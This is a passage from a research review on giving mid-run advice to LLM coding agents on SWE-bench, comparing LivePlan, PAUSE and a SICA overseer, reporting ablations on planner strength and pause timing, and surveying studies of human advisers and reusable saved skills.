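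LivePlan also reduced the share of finished runs with a skipped stage or circular behaviour, from 56% to 34% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40% to 14% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of this reduction is automatic, because LivePlan blocks those actions. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments with Graphectory, rule-based messages cut circular behaviour by more than 90% but did less to stop agents skipping stages. An agent can easily detect that it has repeated a command, but to go back a stage it has to reverse its judgement that it was ready to move on.

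*Cadence* (2026) points out that developers have to adjust LivePlan's rules by hand for each agent, because every agent has its own set of actions. A model that reads the raw record avoids this work, but if the agent keeps working during the review, a serious mistake may become impossible to fix before the advice arrives.

Developers can also train a model to decide when to intervene. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an adviser that checks each action before it runs, then allows it, redirects the agent or pauses for human help. A teacher model with access to the outcomes of recorded runs supplied the training labels. The adviser raised task completion by up to 14% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

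### One pause before the first edit

LivePlan's rules would not detect an agent that goes through every stage in order but is about to make the wrong change. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives advice at a fixed moment, whether or not anything looks wrong.

They chose the moment by studying 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-coder, a fairly small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified. In 476 of them, the agent used its file editor to change the project's source code, not counting scripts it wrote for its own tests. The median first edit came 60% of the way through the run, measured in actions. By then the agent had usually investigated a lot but had not yet committed to a repair.

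PAUSE blocks this first edit. It sends the task and the record so far to a separate planner, leaving out the blocked edit and the reasoning attached to it. The planner has no tools and no access to the hidden tests or the reference patch. It writes one plan with the likely cause, the code to change and the reasons for the repair. The harness adds the plan to the conversation as a user message, and the agent resumes with its history and files intact. The agent may propose the same edit again or do something else, and it gets no further advice.

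With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and Qwen3-coder as the agent, PAUSE improved results on both benchmarks and in all three harnesses. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The paper's abstract gives the gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, so the table shows both measures:

| Benchmark | Harness | Without advice | With PAUSE | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
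|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | 50.2% | 65.0% | 14.8 | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 45.4% | 62.2% | 16.8 | 37% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Pi | 37.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-agent | 28.3% | 43.0% | 14.7 | 52% |

With advice, the agent in OpenHands solved 106 tasks that it had failed without advice and failed 22 that it had solved. The gain in Pi may be smaller because the agent sometimes edited code through shell commands, which PAUSE doesn't intercept. Patel and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

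They also ran LivePlan and SICA's overseer (SICA is the self-rewriting agent) with the same agent and the same advising model. All these runs used SWE-agent, and the costs cover only the adviser:

| Method | Solved, Verified | Adviser cost | Solved, Multilingual | Adviser cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50.2% | $0 | 28.3% | $0 |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26.10 | 39.3% | $16.41 |
| SICA's overseer | 67.6% | $231.71 | 44.3% | $159.63 |
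| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26.13 | 43.0% | $23.68 |

On both SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, PAUSE solved more tasks than LivePlan and fewer than the overseer, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The methods differ much more clearly in cost. PAUSE's planner cost 11% as much as the overseer on Verified and 15% as much on Multilingual. The agent also used about twice as many tokens with the overseer as with PAUSE. LivePlan cost the same as PAUSE on Verified and about 30% less on Multilingual.

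All three methods did slightly worse than no advice on the 43 Rust tasks. The agent solved 19 tasks without advice and between 16 and 18 with it.

In the leap-day example, advising at a fixed moment would give the least informed plan to the agent that most needs advice. In run A, the agent would trace the error to the helper before its first edit, so the planner could confirm the diagnosis. In run B, the agent starts with an edit, so the planner would have little more than the bug report and no way to look for the helper.

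### Timing, plan or planner?

The intervention introduces a pause, a plan and a stronger model at the same time, and any of them might explain the gain. To separate their effects, Patel and colleagues took 223 failed Qwen3-coder runs in OpenHands that they could restore reliably. They rewound each run to the agent's last recorded reasoning step before its first source-code edit. The agent then continued under one of several conditions, with what remained of its original budget. They did the same with 174 failed runs by a second agent, Devstral-small.

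| What the agent received | Qwen3-coder: runs recovered | Devstral-small: runs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 223 (4.0%) | 14 of 174 (8.0%) |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) | 17 (9.8%) |
| A plan from its own model | 12 (5.4%) | 20 (11.5%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 (9.9%) | 12 (6.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) | 29 (16.7%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) | 53 (30.5%) |

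Qwen3-coder recovered 70 more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner than with no advice, but only 3 more with its own model as the planner. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on a stronger planner. The test slightly disadvantages the agent's own model, because it includes only tasks that this model had just failed. Even so, the result supports the assumption behind LivePlan's use of stronger advisers, which is that an adviser only as strong as the agent could add nothing.

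Moving the pause made much less difference. On the 161 failed tasks that the researchers could test at every position, the agent recovered 56 with the pause at the standard point, 43 with it after 20% of the actions, and 50 with it after 90%. It also recovered 50 with the pause immediately before the edit, where PAUSE intervenes during a live run. In paired tests, none of these positions differed from the standard point by a statistically significant amount. Very early advice may be worse, since the planner has less evidence, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

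The plans worked about as well when the agent started again from the beginning as when it resumed mid-run. With the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans, it recovered 81 of the 223 tasks by restarting and 79 by resuming, but restarting took twice as many calls to the agent's model. The first investigation may still have been important as evidence for the planner.

Plans from a weak model can make an agent less successful. Patel and colleagues also rewound 178 runs that had succeeded. When the agent resumed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 26 of these runs failed, compared with 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 with no plan. Over all 500 tasks, resuming with Qwen3-30B-Thinking's plans lowered the share solved from 45.6% to 43.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised it to 58.2%.

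The comparisons don't include GPT-5.6 Sol working on the tasks alone. A planner that names the cause and describes the repair may have done most of the difficult work, leaving the agent only to implement it. The planner may also have memorized some of the fixes, because the issues are public and could have been in its training data, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. PAUSE is therefore good evidence that a cheap model can act on an expensive model's diagnosis, but weaker evidence for coaching in how to work, because the plans address the bug, not the agent's habits. The request to reconsider, which is closer to process feedback, recovered only four more runs than no advice.

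### Experiments with human advisers

An experienced developer could in principle take the planner's place, and one pause per run would be far less tiring than a review every 30 seconds. But these results don't show how well a person would do in that role. A developer may know things that aren't in the record, such as what the software's users want. That knowledge would do little to raise a benchmark score, because the tests fix in advance what counts as success. The first edit may also be the wrong time to ask a person for advice, since surveyed developers mostly wanted agents to pause over critical code and ambiguous instructions.

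The closest controlled experiments with human advisers are about drawing. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments with 737 participants. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes images in code. In each round, an instructor compared the picture with the current drawing and wrote instructions, and GPT-5 wrote new code. A selector then kept either the new drawing or the previous one. After up to 15 rounds, other people rated how closely the drawings resembled the original.

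People and GPT-5 did about equally well as instructors and selectors in the first round. Over the following rounds, the drawings improved under human direction and got worse under GPT-5's. The table shows the average ratings in the last three rounds:

| | People selected | GPT-5 selected |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the instructions | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 wrote the instructions | 2.27 | 1.68 |

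Who wrote the instructions mattered more than who selected the drawings. When people wrote them, changing the selector made no statistically significant difference (2.70 versus 2.88). Human instructions averaged 18 words and mostly stated what to change. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the target in detail, but limiting them to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 advised a copy of itself, an arrangement that also achieved little in PAUSE. Claude Opus 4.5 did better as instructor and selector, at 2.25, but still worse than people. The human advantage may also be specific to pictures, which people can compare at a glance. The advice came between complete drawings and was about the result, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can improve how an agent investigates a bug.

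*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to coaching on process. Its tool, VibeTrace, displays a coding agent's run as a diagram. A user can go back to any earlier step, add advice and let the agent continue from there on a new branch. In a test with 20 people, the diagram raised accuracy on questions about recorded runs from 76% to 95% and cut the average answering time from 100 seconds to 44.

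Eight experienced users also tried the tool on real tasks. One had asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to the point just before it started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. The agent then asked him several questions, and the result suited him better. This human process feedback apparently worked, but the study had no comparison group. In the tool's benchmark test, a program gave the feedback instead. When a patch failed the tests, it sent the agent a fixed hint to look more carefully for the root cause.

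Another experiment involved working engineers, but a model gave the advice. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's misbehaviour and adds a correction to its run. In a live comparison, engineers using the system intervened 4.2% less often per session. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%.

Other studies have people give advice at a different stage, or only observe how people intervene. In *UpBench* (2025), experts comment on failed jobs and the agent tries again. Many of these second attempts succeed, although some presumably would have without the comments. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes that the Copilot agent had proposed to software projects. People did not intervene in 58% of them. When they did, the agent's next run was about 21 iterations shorter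 than its first, perhaps only because less work remained.

There therefore still seems to be no controlled test of people advising a repository agent mid-run. Such a test would need a rule for when the advisers should speak, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents don't yet have a principled way to identify those moments and offer users the choice.

### Why good advice may not help the next run

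Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so advice from one run can help the next only if someone saves it. Even then, the most useful advice for one run is often the hardest to reuse. Telling the agent which leap-year condition is faulty would fix that bug at once. A general reminder to trace errors before editing would help less with that bug but could also be used on others. LivePlan's standard messages, which could apply to any task, added 2–6 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, while the full system, which included task-specific advice, added 5–15.

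A correction may not last until the end of the run. *Wink* checks for recovery only in the 15 steps after each intervention, and counts a recovery if the misbehaviour doesn't return and the agent makes clear progress. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that separate measurements would be needed to tell whether the whole task succeeds and whether the problem returns in later runs.

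Advice saved from one run may not apply to a later one. VibeTrace turns successful corrections into short written skills, each with a description of when to use it. After the meal application, it saved a skill that tells the agent to settle the visual design with the user before building anything, if the design is still open. The agent later used this skill on another project by the same user, but a developer who wanted a quick prototype might find the same questions a nuisance. VibeTrace has a language model estimate whether each correction is reusable and safe, to filter out advice that is too specific, ambiguous or misleading, but these estimates can be wrong.

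Yan and colleagues tested whether saved skills help with new tasks. The agent collected skills from 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the simulated feedback, and then attempted 20 others five times each without further advice. It succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts. An agent with no skills succeeded in 65, as did one whose skills came from runs without feedback. The cost per task fell by 15.5%. With only 20 tasks, the difference of three successes could easily be due to chance.
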